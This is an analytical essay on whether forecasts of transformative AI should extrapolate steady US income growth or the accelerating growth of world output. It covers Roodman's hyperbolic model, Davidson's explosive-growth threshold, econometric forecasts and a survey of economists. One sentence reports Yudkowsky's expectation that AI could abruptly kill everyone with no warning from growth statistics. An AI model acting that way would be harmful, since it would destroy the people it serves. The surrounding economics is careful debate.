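# Steady growth in the leading economy or accelerating growth in the world: which record should forecasts of transformative AI extrapolate?

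## The two growth records and how they fit together

Forecasts that reach many decades ahead rely heavily on past growth, and the two long records of it suggest different futures. Income per person in the United States has grown steadily, by about 2 percent a year, since 1870. World output has grown faster and faster since the beginnings of farming, from a few hundredths of a percent a year at first to 3 to 4 percent a year for most of the last century. If the American trend continues, average income there in 2100 will be a little over four times today's. Extrapolating the world trend instead gives infinite output around the middle of this century, which is impossible but may still be a sign that growth is about to change a great deal.

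The disagreement matters to people forecasting when very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive, because some of them define such AI by its effect on world growth.

### Levels, rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. GDP per capita is GDP divided by population, and economists treat it as average income. Gross world product (GWP) is the total for the whole world, so it equals world population times average income. Economists adjust all three for inflation. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put GWP in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 each. The figure for 2019 was about $74 trillion, roughly 46,000 times as much.

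The frontier economy is the country, or group of countries, with the most advanced technology and the highest income per person. For the period since about 1900, economists usually use the United States to represent it. Poorer countries can grow faster than the frontier for a while by adopting methods already in use there, as Japan did after the Second World War. Economists call this catch-up growth.

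Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays constant. The doubling time then stays constant too, and at a growth rate *g* it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used Roodman's data to date the points at which world growth first passed 0.03, 0.3 and 3 percent a year. Those rates differ enormously in what they mean for a human lifetime:

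| Annual growth | Doubling time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | World output around 5000 BCE |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | World output around 1400 |
| 2% | 35 years | US income per person since 1870 |
| 3% | 23 years | World output shortly after 1900 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | No precedent for the world as a whole |

Economists compare such rates by eye on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Charles Jones (2016), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, plotted American income per person this way, and a line rising at 2.0 percent a year runs close to the data for nearly 150 years, with the Great Depression as the one conspicuous departure. Robert Lucas (2004), in *The Industrial Revolution*, plotted world production since the year 1000 on the same kind of scale,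 and his curve bends upward.

A curve that steepens on a logarithmic chart is super-exponential: the percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Hyperbolic growth is a special case, and it is the source of the forecasts of infinity. Here the growth rate rises as a power of the level of output. With *Y* for output and *s* and *B* for constants,

growth rate of *Y* = *s* × *Y*^*B*

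When *B* is zero, the growth rate is *s* and growth is exponential. When *B* is positive, a larger economy grows faster. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the essay, Roodman (2020) estimated *B* at 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68 percent as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take 13.7, 9.3 and 6.4 years, and the infinite series of doublings takes 63 years in total. A hyperbolic curve therefore reaches infinity at a finite date, 2047 in Roodman's preferred estimate.

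Super-exponential growth can continue forever without output becoming infinite at any date, as in a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee that Roodman points to.

### An identity that links the records

When two quantities multiply together, their growth rates add, to a close approximation. World output is population times average world income. Average world income, in turn, is frontier income times the ratio of world income to frontier income. So:

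growth of world output ≈ growth of frontier income per person + growth of the ratio of world to frontier income + growth of world population

The middle term, the contribution of catch-up, is positive when poorer countries gain on the leader and negative when they fall further behind. It can also turn negative when a growing share of humanity lives in poorer countries, even if every country keeps pace with the leader. Davidson notes that many economists divide world growth into these three parts.

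By Lucas's figures, world production, measured in 1985 dollars, rose from $6.5 trillion in 1960 to $31 trillion in 2000, or 4 percent a year. Population rose from 3 billion to 6.1 billion, or about 1.8 percent a year, which leaves roughly 2.2 percent for growth in income per person. (Lucas rounds differently and gets 2.3.) By Jones's figures, American income per person grew by 2.16 percent a year between 1950 and 2007. The frontier term therefore accounts for nearly all of the growth in world income per person, and the catch-up term is near zero.

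The catch-up term is a world average, so it can be zero even for the decades in which Japan, South Korea and Taiwan grew so fast. Lucas found that inequality between countries was about as wide in 1990 as in 1960, because the successes were offset by countries that had hardly grown richer, many of them in Africa, where population grew nearly as fast as output.

Nearly half of world growth in those forty years came from population growth, so world output could grow at 4 percent a year while output per person in the leading economy grew at 2 percent.

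Before 1800, population growth accounts for almost all growth in world output. Lucas estimates that output and population each grew by a third of 1 percent a year in the eighteenth century, which implies no growth in income per person. For most of its twelve thousand years, then, the world-output record is close to being a population record expressed in dollars. The American record excludes population growth by construction, so the two records measure different things. This difference bears directly on whether the old acceleration can resume, because a growing number of people drove that acceleration for most of history.

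The identity also limits how long catch-up can raise world growth. Average world income cannot exceed frontier income, so the ratio of the first to the second cannot rise above one. If the ratio rose from a quarter to one over a century, catch-up would add 1.4 percentage points a year to world growth during that century and nothing afterwards. This is why Roodman treats frontier growth as the only possible source of permanent growth in world income per person.

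This is a good argument for watching the frontier. If population levels off and catch-up growth ends, only the frontier term remains. But that does not mean the frontier term will stay at 2 percent, and it would be circular to assume that it will.

### Four differences at once

The American record and the world-output record differ in place, unit, start date and data quality. Much of the dispute comes from attributing the combined effect of these differences to just one of them.

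The two records cover different places. A record of the leading economy excludes catch-up growth, since the leader has nobody to catch up with, but it depends on which economy is chosen as the leader. Davidson observes that constant growth is less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole than in the United States. For most of history, the United States cannot be used as the leader. Roodman used France instead, because it was near the frontier in both Roman and modern times and because wage and price records give good coverage from 1280 onward.

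The choice between income per person and total output matters even within one country, because growth can hold steady in the first while slowing in the second. By Roodman's figures, American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, and income per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. If income per person had grown at that average rate in both decades, total output would have grown by about 4.6 percent a year in the 1820s and 2.4 percent in the 2010s.

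The start date may matter most. Davidson examined how the shape of each series changes when the early data drop out:

| Series | Starting from | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| US income per person | 1800 or earlier | Super-exponential |
| US income per person | 1870 | Roughly exponential, slower since 2000 |
| World output | 10,000 BCE | Super-exponential |
| World output | 1950 | Typically sub-exponential (the growth rate falls) |

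The US and world growth records look far more alike over matching periods than the usual comparison implies. Both accelerate if the data go back far enough, and neither shows a clear acceleration since the middle of the twentieth century. Jones, whose chart is the standard evidence for steady growth, warns that the straight line is "most certainly misleading" as a guide to earlier history. Much of the difference between steady 2 percent growth and accelerating growth therefore comes from starting the data in 1870 rather than 10,000 BCE, and less than one might think comes from looking at the United States rather than the world.

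The data are much better for the American record than for the world record. American figures since 1929 come from official national accounts, and for earlier years Jones used estimates by the economist Angus Maddison. There is very little to measure for the ancient world. A historical population database that Roodman consulted gives margins of error of 1 percent for the year 2000, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE.

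Estimates of ancient incomes are even less certain. Maddison gives world averages for the years 1 and 1000, then none until 1500. Roodman assumed subsistence income for 10,000 BCE and filled the gaps by letting income rise and fall with population. As a result, his series shows average world income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, although historians think European incomes rose after the plague because survivors had more land each. Some of the smoothness of the ancient record therefore comes from Roodman's interpolation.

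Davidson gave some weight to both records, leaning towards the frontier record for the near future because its data are recent and reliable. For more distant dates, Davidson leaned increasingly towards the world-output record, whose data are poor but cover a longer period. That seems a sensible place to begin, but it treats the length of a record as a merit in itself, when a long record helps only if the forces behind its early part still operate.

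### The outside view and the growth threshold

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of making a forecast. An inside view starts from the particulars of the case, and an outside view from the record of similar past cases. A builder taking the outside view would estimate how long a kitchen will take by looking up how long other kitchens took. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky reported that adding an outside view to an inside one makes forecasts more accurate.

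Roodman's paper applies the inside and outside views to the world economy. On the inside view, population growth is slowing and catch-up will run out, so world growth should settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. Roodman cites as an example Lucas's *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (2000), which simulates world incomes based on the spread of technology between countries. For the outside view, Roodman sets these details aside and asks how the growth rate has changed as world output rose.

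The two labels do not exactly match the two records, because a straight line through 150 years of American income is also a forecast from past cases. The disagreement is over which part of the past counts as similar to the coming decades, and Kahneman and Tversky gave no rule for deciding that.

Open Philanthropy funded work on the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know how much time was left. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP to grow by roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate. Davidson called anything above 30 percent explosive growth. Defining transformative AI by its effect on growth leaves open how the AI works and lets economic history count as evidence. A strong reason to expect GWP to grow about 3 percent a year until 2100 would be an equally strong reason to rule out transformative AI this century.

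By Davidson's dates, the world growth rate took about 6,400 years to rise tenfold from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and about 500 years to rise tenfold again to 3 percent. Reaching the 30 percent threshold would take another tenfold increase.

The definition misses some outcomes that most people would call transformative. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI abruptly kills everyone. In that scenario, growth statistics would give no warning. Even in better outcomes, explosive growth may start some time after the AI is built. Davidson provisionally allowed twenty years for the economy to accumulate enough machines, but expected the actual delay to be shorter.

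## The case for extrapolating from the leading economy

Extending the American record to 2100 gives no explosive growth, because growth stays at 2 percent a year and never reaches the 30 percent threshold. Davidson counts a marked slowdown, or a rise to 4 percent a year, as versions of the same position, and either would also leave the world far short of explosive growth. The case depends on how steady the American record is and on whether the leading economy is the right one to extrapolate from.

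### How steady the American record is

By Jones's figures, American income per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 prices. That is a nearly 17-fold increase, or just under 2 percent a year, over a period that included two world wars and the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Jones also gives averages for shorter periods:

| Period | Annual growth of US income per person |
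|---|---|
| 1870–2007 | 2.03% |
| 1870–1929 | 1.76% |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23% |
| 1900–1950 | 2.06% |
| 1950–2007 | 2.16% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82% |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55% |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72% |

Jones divided the record at 1929 because that year, like 2007, was a peak of the business cycle. Annual growth was almost half a percentage point faster after 1929 than before. Income rose 5.6-fold between 1929 and 2007, but would have risen only 3.9-fold at the earlier rate. Dividing the record at 1950 shrinks the difference between the two rates to a tenth of a point. Jones warns against interpreting the higher later rate as acceleration, since growth after 1950 slowed, recovered and slowed again.

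American growth has risen much less than it would have under the kind of acceleration Roodman finds in world output. In his curve, the growth rate rises as the 0.55th power of output. Typical American income was about four times as high in 1929–2007 as in 1870–1929, so if American growth had risen with income in the same way, the rate would have more than doubled between the two periods, but it rose by about a quarter.

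The Great Depression was the most severe interruption to steady growth. Income per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years, yet by 1939 it was passing its 1929 peak, and a decade later steady growth had returned. Income in 1939 was still well below its old trend, since ten more years of growth at the earlier rate of 1.76 percent would have raised it by 19 percent. But growth averaged more after 1929 than before, and by 2007 income was above the old trend. The recovery is consistent with a stable underlying path, although the faster growth afterwards leaves some doubt about whether the economy returned to the same one.

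The components of growth were much less steady than the total. Jones breaks down growth in output per hour in American private business, which averaged 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013. Changes in the workforce, including better education, contributed 0.3 points of this, and a rise in capital relative to output contributed 0.1. Total factor productivity (TFP), the growth that more labour or capital does not account for, contributed 2.0 points. Economists often treat TFP as a measure of technological progress. Its contribution fell from 3.2 points a year in 1948–1973 to 0.8 in 1973–1990, then rose to 2.3 in the late 1990s. The 2 percent average is therefore a more reliable forecast for the next half century than for the next twenty years.

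The exact average also depends on which historical estimates one uses. With a different series, Davidson found that American income rose 14-fold between 1870 and 2016, or about 1.8 percent a year.

Other rich countries have less regular records. England's total output has grown roughly exponentially since 1800, but on average it grew faster after the First World War than before. In Jones's figures, income per person in Western Europe and the United States together grew 1.24 percent a year from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94 percent a year from 1900 to 2006. Britain led the world economy for much of the nineteenth century, so a forecaster in 1870 would probably have studied the British record. Economists chose the American record later, knowing that the United States had gone on to lead, and some of its regularity may be luck.

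### Why look at the leader

Besides the better data, the main reason to prefer this record is that new technology has to appear at the frontier before anyone else can adopt it. World output includes China's growth, which averaged 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018, but much of that was catch-up. The frontier is therefore a better guide to whether technological progress is speeding up, and the American record shows no sign of acceleration.

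Steady growth at the frontier is a problem for anyone who expects the old acceleration of world output to continue, because world output cannot accelerate for long unless the frontier does too, as Davidson acknowledges. Davidson estimates that the acceleration of world output paused around 1970, and output has grown 5.4-fold since. At the frontier the pause has lasted about 120 years, during which output has grown between 10-fold and 15-fold. Whether measured in years or in output growth, the departure from accelerating growth is two to three times as large at the frontier as in the world as a whole.

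The pause is all the more striking because frontier countries were putting a rising share of their income into research, and more countries, such as Japan, were joining the frontier. If larger economies grow faster because they produce more ideas, both changes should have raised growth.

Someone who thinks growth is accelerating could answer that the frontier advances in spurts and catch-up growth fills the gaps between them. Davidson finds this reply weak. For world output to follow a smooth curve, catch-up growth would have to offset the frontier's pauses almost exactly, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

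The case also depends on the other two sources of world growth, population growth and catch-up by poorer countries, fading. The United Nations projects that population growth will slow considerably this century. Catch-up could take much longer to fade, because convergence between countries has been slow.

### Turning the record into a forecast

Climate economists need forecasts of this length because future output affects how much carbon dioxide people emit and how well they can afford to cut emissions or adapt to a warmer climate.

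Most of them use a growth model. In the simple version that Davidson describes, an equation gives output *Y* from technology *A*, capital *K* (machines, buildings and so on) and labour *L*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^*β*

The constants *α* and *β* usually add to one, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. The forecaster takes future labour from United Nations population projections and assumes technology grows at its average rate since 1900. Next year's capital is this year's capital, plus the share of output people invest, minus what wears out. The forecaster calculates next year's output from these three inputs, then repeats the calculation for each year until 2100. More elaborate versions treat each country separately and let poorer countries' technology approach the frontier. Most of the forecasts Davidson found put growth in world income per person at between 1 and 3 percent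 a year.

In the model, each extra machine adds less output than the last if the number of workers stays the same, so investment alone cannot keep income per person rising. Long-run growth in income per person depends only on the growth of technology, which the forecaster set to its twentieth-century rate. Davidson concludes that such models support steady growth no better than the raw data do. Modern growth theories can also produce steady growth, but economists designed them with the American record in mind, as Jones points out, so their agreement with it is not independent evidence.

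Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, took a statistical approach that gives probabilities as well as a central forecast. They used income per person in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017, and filtered out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years. Their model divides the logarithm of a country's income into a frontier factor, which is the same for all countries, and the country's own distance from that factor. For past years, they tied the frontier factor to average income in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Growth of the factor in any year consists of short-lived noise and an underlying rate *m*, which changes slowly:

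*m*(this year) = *μ* + *ρ* × (*m*(last year) − *μ*) + a random shock

Here *μ* is the long-run average growth rate and *ρ* is a number slightly below one. If last year's underlying rate was one percentage point above average, this year's will be slightly less than one point above it, before the new shock is added. Müller and colleagues assumed that half of any gap from the average disappears within 50 to 150 years. Growth can therefore stay unusually high or low for decades, but it always drifts back to the same average.

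That average is an estimated 1.9 percent a year. A constant 1.9 percent lies inside the model's 67 percent range for the underlying rate in every year since 1900. The frontier record is therefore consistent with a constant underlying rate, but the test is lenient. Müller and colleagues found that the data contain very little information about how much the underlying rate varies, and their final estimate of this variation hardly differs from their starting assumption. An earlier model by Adrian Raftery and colleagues used the United States itself as the common factor and gave it a constant growth rate that changed once, in 1973.

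For the next hundred years, the central forecast for the frontier is again 1.9 percent a year. The 67 percent range for the United States runs from 0.7 to 2.6 percent, so average income might only double in a century or might rise about 13-fold. Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) also stress the wide uncertainty in the journal version of the work, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*. Even so, the top of the range is far below 30 percent.

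The frontier factor matters most for forecasts of other countries. When Müller and colleagues extended each country's own record separately, South Korea became more than six times as rich as the United States within a century, while the Central African Republic kept getting poorer. Linking every country to the frontier removes such results. This is a good argument against extending the trend of a country that is catching up, but a weaker one against extending the trend of world output, since the world as a whole has had no leader to catch up with.

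The model's convergence is also partly an assumption. Incomes were more widely spread across countries in 2017 than in 1950, but the model still has every country's expected income slowly approach the same path. The time a country takes to halve its deviation from that path mostly falls between 78 and 502 years.

Müller and colleagues tested their model by fitting it to data ending in 1977, 1987 and 1997 and forecasting the following decades. The forecasts for the frontier held up, but there were only six of them and they overlapped. For other countries, the forecasts from 1977 were too optimistic, and about half the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted range.

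### What a fixed average rules out

Davidson mainly objects that models of this kind exclude acceleration before anyone fits them to data. In these models, growth always returns to a fixed average, so fitting one to a record of obvious acceleration would still produce a constant long-run rate.

Müller and colleagues' model caps the long-run standard deviation of the underlying growth rate, which measures how far the rate typically strays from its average, at 2 percentage points. Even at that cap, sustained growth of 30 percent would lie about twelve standard deviations above the average, so its probability is practically zero. The data have almost no influence on this standard deviation, so the near-zero probability comes from the model's assumption.

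Davidson accepts much of the reply that a model need not allow for things absent from the data. Every model leaves something out, and the frontier record since 1900 contains no hint of acceleration. If economists added a parameter that let growth speed up or slow down, and fitted the model to data since 1900, Davidson thinks they would probably find that growth is very likely slowing, with a small chance that it is accelerating slightly, which would hardly change the central forecast.

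This reply supports the central forecast well, but it gives less support to the near-zero probability of explosive growth. Even if slight acceleration is unlikely, it is far more likely than a twelve-standard-deviation event, and it leads to explosive growth if it continues long enough.

About 150 years without a break is also weaker evidence than it sounds that the trend will continue. Suppose that a break is equally likely in every year, but at an unknown rate, and that all possible rates seem equally plausible beforehand. After *n* years without a break, the chance of another *k* years without one is *n*/(*n* + *k*). For the American record since 1870, this gives about a two-in-three chance that the trend continues until 2100. The remaining third includes slowdowns as well as accelerations, and the calculation ignores everything economists know about growth, so it is a poor guide to the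 chance of explosive growth in particular. But the length of the record alone doesn't justify putting the probability of a break close to zero.

### What economists expect

Expert opinion might be a better reason, since experts can allow for events that no model includes. Christensen (2015) similarly argued, when planning a survey of economists, that simulations from limited historical data may not be informative enough because the process behind productivity growth changes over time.

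Christensen and colleagues published the survey in 2018. They asked economists nominated by a panel of peers to estimate average annual growth in world income per person up to 2100. Each economist gave a central estimate and values for the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles; the 90th is the growth rate that the economist thinks has only a 10 percent chance of being exceeded. Christensen and colleagues trimmed extreme answers, averaged the rest and fitted a normal distribution to the result. The distribution has a mean of 2.06 percent a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points.

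The middle 80 percent of that distribution runs from about 0.6 to 3.5 percent. At the bottom of the range, average world income in 2100 would be 1.6 times its 2018 level, and at the top about 16 times. Davidson converted income to world output using the United Nations' central population projection, and found that uncertainty about population matters much less than uncertainty about income. No economist's 90th percentile was above 6 percent. Davidson considers these forecasts the steady-growth position's most compelling evidence against explosive growth, because the respondents were free to predict a break in the trend and gave it little weight.

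Several features of the survey weaken this evidence. The economists rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 on average. Christensen and colleagues showed them growth data for 1900–2000 and asked them a warm-up question about recent American growth, but did not show them data on the longer acceleration or mention advanced AI. They also did not ask about outcomes with less than a 10 percent chance. Finally, people tend to give ranges that are too narrow on questions like these. The survey included practice questions to counter this, but the bias is hard to remove.

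The survey also asked about average growth over the whole period, which could be fairly low even if explosive growth began near the end. A 30 percent average for the century would lie about 25 standard deviations above the survey's mean. But if income per person grew at 2 percent a year from 2018 until 2095 and then at 30 percent for five years, the average would be about 3.5 percent, roughly the 90th percentile of the combined distribution. Ten years of 30 percent growth at the end of the century would raise the average to about 5 percent. Probably few of the economists had such a late burst in mind, but their answers are much stronger evidence against explosive growth by 2050 than against its beginning in the 2090s.

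## The case for extrapolating from world output

Extending the world-output record gives explosive growth within decades. The growth rate has risen about a hundredfold since the early days of farming, and the second tenfold rise took far less time than the first. Roodman makes the fullest case for expecting this pattern to continue. The technical paper behind the essay reached a preprint server only in May 2026, but its data end in 2019. Its estimates of GWP imply these growth rates:

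| Period | GWP at the start (billions of 1990 dollars) | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.005% |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 2.0 | 0.035% |
| 1000–500 BCE | 22 | 0.14% |
| 1–1000 CE | 78 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 120 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 274 | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 397 | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 741 | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 5,318 | 4.9% |
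| 1973–2019 | 16,009 | 3.4% |

Davidson dates the first growth above 3 percent to shortly after 1900, which looks about fifty years too early. Growth averaged only 2.1 percent between 1870 and 1913 and did not average more than 3 percent in any of the table's periods until after 1950. With the later date, the second tenfold rise took about 550 years instead of 500, which hardly changes the pattern. The table also shows two long interruptions, with slower growth in the first millennium than before it and slower growth after 1973 than in the previous two decades.

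### Why the whole world, and why total output

The usual definition of transformative AI refers to growth in gross world product, so the record of world output measures the quantity forecasters want to predict. A forecaster who starts from American income must also make assumptions about population and how fast poorer countries catch up.

A deeper reason is that ideas cross borders. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but any number can know how to make one. Roodman cites Thomas Jefferson's comparison of sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another, which leaves the first as bright as before. A discovery in one country can therefore raise output in every country where people learn of it. If growth comes mainly from ideas, the right economy to study is the whole area in which ideas circulate, which is much larger than the United States.

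The world had several such areas before 1500, because the Americas had no regular contact with Europe or Asia. Roodman considered modelling the continents separately, which would have provided independent tests, but the American and African data were too poor. Eurasia accounts for most of world output throughout, so the early part of the world record is in effect Eurasian, and leaving out the other continents makes little difference.

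Total output is relevant because the number of people affects how many ideas appear. If population doubles while average income stays the same, twice as many people might have a useful idea, and there is twice as much output to support their work. A record of income per person would show no change. For most of history, new ideas also increased the population, since better farming methods fed more people. Roodman modeled output rather than population because output is a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate.

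*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that world output from the year 1 to 1973 rose roughly with the square of population, because output per person was rising too. The almost perfect fit is weak evidence about causes, since any two series that rise steeply towards the end tend to fit each other well.

Forecasters who use world output also don't have to choose a leading economy in advance, which is useful because nobody knows which country will lead in 2100. The world total includes countries that fell behind as well as those that succeeded.

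The length of the forecast matters as well. A forecast to 2100 covers about 75 years. The American record since 1870 contains two periods of that length, and the world record contains about 160, although the data for most of them are very sparse.

A long record also shows that a pause in acceleration can end. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, notes that growth seems to have risen until about the year 1, slowed for a thousand years and then picked up again. By Roodman's figures, a forecaster in the year 1000 who extrapolated the previous millennium's growth rate would have expected world output to double in about 1,600 years. By 1913, output had risen 23-fold. That pause lasted much longer than the present one, so about 120 years of steady frontier growth is not enough to rule out another acceleration.

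### How accelerating growth leads to infinity

In the hyperbolic law, the growth rate *g* depends on output *Y*:

*g* = *s* × *Y*^*B*

The growth rate is the yearly increase in output divided by output. Multiplying both sides by *Y* therefore gives the increase itself:

d*Y*/d*t* = *s* × *Y*^(1+*B*)

To see where this leads, consider the quantity *Y*^(−*B*), which gets smaller as output gets larger. By the chain rule of calculus, its rate of change is

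−*B* × *Y*^(−*B*−1) × d*Y*/d*t* = −*sB*

Output has cancelled out of the right-hand side, so *Y*^(−*B*) falls by the same amount every year. On a chart it is a straight line sloping down, and it reaches zero at a definite date. But *Y*^(−*B*) can be zero only if *Y* is infinite. The line starts at *Y*^(−*B*) and falls by *sB* a year, so the wait is *Y*^(−*B*)/(*sB*) years. Since *g* = *s* × *Y*^*B*, this simplifies to

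years until infinity = 1/(*Bg*)

The time until projected output becomes infinite depends only on *B* and the current growth rate. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for *B* means that the growth rate doubles whenever output rises about 3.5-fold, because 3.5^0.55 is roughly 2. At that value, output would become infinite in about 600 years if it is now growing at 0.3 percent a year, about 60 years at 3 percent and 6 years at 30 percent.

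Under the law, the growth rate rises tenfold in nine-tenths of the time left before output becomes infinite. That gives about 5,500 years for the rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, 550 years for the rise to 3 percent and 55 years for the rise to 30 percent. Davidson's dates give 6,400 and 500 years for the first two rises, an impressive match for a law with a single exponent.

The table of growth rates allows a rough check on *B*. Typical output was about 3,800 times as high in 1950–1973 as in 5000–4000 BCE, and growth was about 140 times as fast, which makes *B* about 0.60. Using 1973–2019 as the final period gives 0.48. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a page from a research project on the future of AI, uses economist Bradford DeLong's older estimates of world output. It finds that doubling the size of the economy multiplied its yearly increase in dollars by between 2^1.5 and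 2^1.75. Under exponential growth the increase would only double, so this result puts *B* between 0.5 and 0.75.

*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) plots one divided by world output, which is *Y*^(−*B*) with *B* equal to 1. The points fall close to a straight line from 1000 to 1955, after which output grows more slowly than the line implies. The higher *B* comes partly from leaving out most of the ancient data. The chart also compresses all recent output into a narrow band near zero, where even large percentage errors are hard to see.

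In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same law to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

### Adding chance to the law

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman added them with stochastic calculus, the mathematics of quantities that chance keeps pushing up or down, which financial economists use to price options. In the model, growth over any short interval has three parts:

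growth of *Y* = *s* × *Y*^*B* + *δ* + a random shock

The constant *δ* allows for steady losses, such as forgotten skills, and turns out to be almost zero. The shocks have lasting effects because growth depends on output. A plague that reduces output also reduces later growth, and an early invention of the wheel raises growth from then on. The model also works with unevenly spaced data, which is useful because the first two data points are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine.

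For any values of its constants, the model gives the probability of moving from each recorded level of output to the next. Roodman chose the values that make the whole recorded sequence most probable, giving the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. This gives a *B* of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A version of the model with exponential growth fits far worse, and a statistical test decisively rejects it.

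In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer fitted the hyperbolic law to world population with a simpler method and found a *B* of about 1. Roodman gets 0.56 for population. Roodman compared the two methods by generating artificial histories with a known *B* and trying to recover it with each. The estimates from Kremer's method were nearly three times as widely scattered as those from Roodman's.

Roodman then simulated 10,000 possible histories, all starting from world output in 10,000 BCE. In a sample of twenty, output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE in one history and has not reached it by 5000 CE in others. Actual world output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, so real history looks ordinary among them. This match is weaker support for the model than it sounds, because Roodman chose the constants to fit this one history, and a model that allows such different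 histories rules out very little.

When the simulations start from 2019 output, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of them. The 95 percent confidence range for that median year is 16 years either way. Davidson used the same model to estimate the first year of growth above 30 percent, and got a median of 2043 and an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065.

If the equation is correct and stays correct, the chance that a path never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. Because the figure depends on that assumption, it is no guide to how confident anyone should be about the real economy.

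Decisions about which data to use move the date by as much as three decades:

| Data used | *B* | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman mildly prefers the last row. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the period before language, when new techniques may have spread no faster than the descendants of their inventors. Using only one figure per decade after 1950 keeps short booms and slumps from distorting the estimate of long-run acceleration. Both reasons are sensible, but neither makes 2047 much more credible than 2073.

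Errors in the ancient figures seem to matter less. Reducing the earliest by almost two-thirds, and later ones by progressively less, moves the median only to 2050. However, this does not test for figures that are too high at some dates and too low at others.

The model fits income per person much worse than total output. When Roodman fitted it to average world income, and then to French income, half of the simulated histories reached infinity by about 6600 BCE. Incomes barely changed for thousands of years and then rose suddenly, which is hard to reproduce with a one-variable equation. The equation also makes more sense for total output, because societies reinvest part of their output in the things that produce it.

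### Where the law misses

Roodman also ran a harder test, fitting the model only to the data before each date and then checking where the next observation fell in the predicted range. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly over the range, with no connection between one and the next. Instead, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the earlier record implied, even when the model was fitted to data that included its first decades. This is evidence against the claim in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* that industrialisation had no effect on the path of world output.

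The four observations since 1990 are all below what the law predicts. With Roodman's estimates of *s* and *B*, the law gives growth of less than 2 percent a year at the output of 1950, but the economy grew by 4.7 percent a year in the 1950s. At the output of 2000, it gives nearly 5 percent, and actual growth over the next decade was 3.9 percent a year. At the output of 2019, it gives about 7 percent, more than twice the actual rate.

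The gap helps to explain why the median date is so close. In the model, growth depends on the level of output, not on the economy's recent growth rate, so the simulated paths start at about 7 percent. The 1/(*Bg*) formula gives about 26 years until output becomes infinite at 7 percent growth and about 60 at 3 percent, so starting from the actual growth rate would give a later date.

AI Impacts also finds that growth fell well behind the long-run trend in the twentieth century. Its extrapolations from points between 1300 and 1950 predict infinite output late in that century. The tenfold steps also predict too much growth. If growth passed 3 percent in the early 1950s and the law had kept holding, growth would have passed 30 percent by about 2010.

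Random shocks do not convincingly explain the recent shortfall. The shocks in the model get larger as output grows, and Roodman's estimates imply that a typical one would now equal about 10 percent of output a year. Yet annual growth in the same data has stayed between about −1 and 7 percent since 1950. Roodman acknowledges that the fixed form of the random term may misstate the role of chance. With smaller, more realistic shocks, the slow growth of recent decades would be even harder to reconcile with the law.

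Roodman replies that nobody can tell yet whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause of a century or so. This is fair, and the pause in the first millennium supports it, but it shows only that another acceleration is possible. The simple law has already done badly at forecasting twenty or thirty years ahead.

### Why acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth

The hyperbolic law fits the data and also follows from standard growth models after one natural change. In the model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, as in the climate economists' models, output adds to capital, but technology and labour grow at rates that the economist chooses. Roodman objects that economists assume constant growth in such models and so cannot claim to have explained it.

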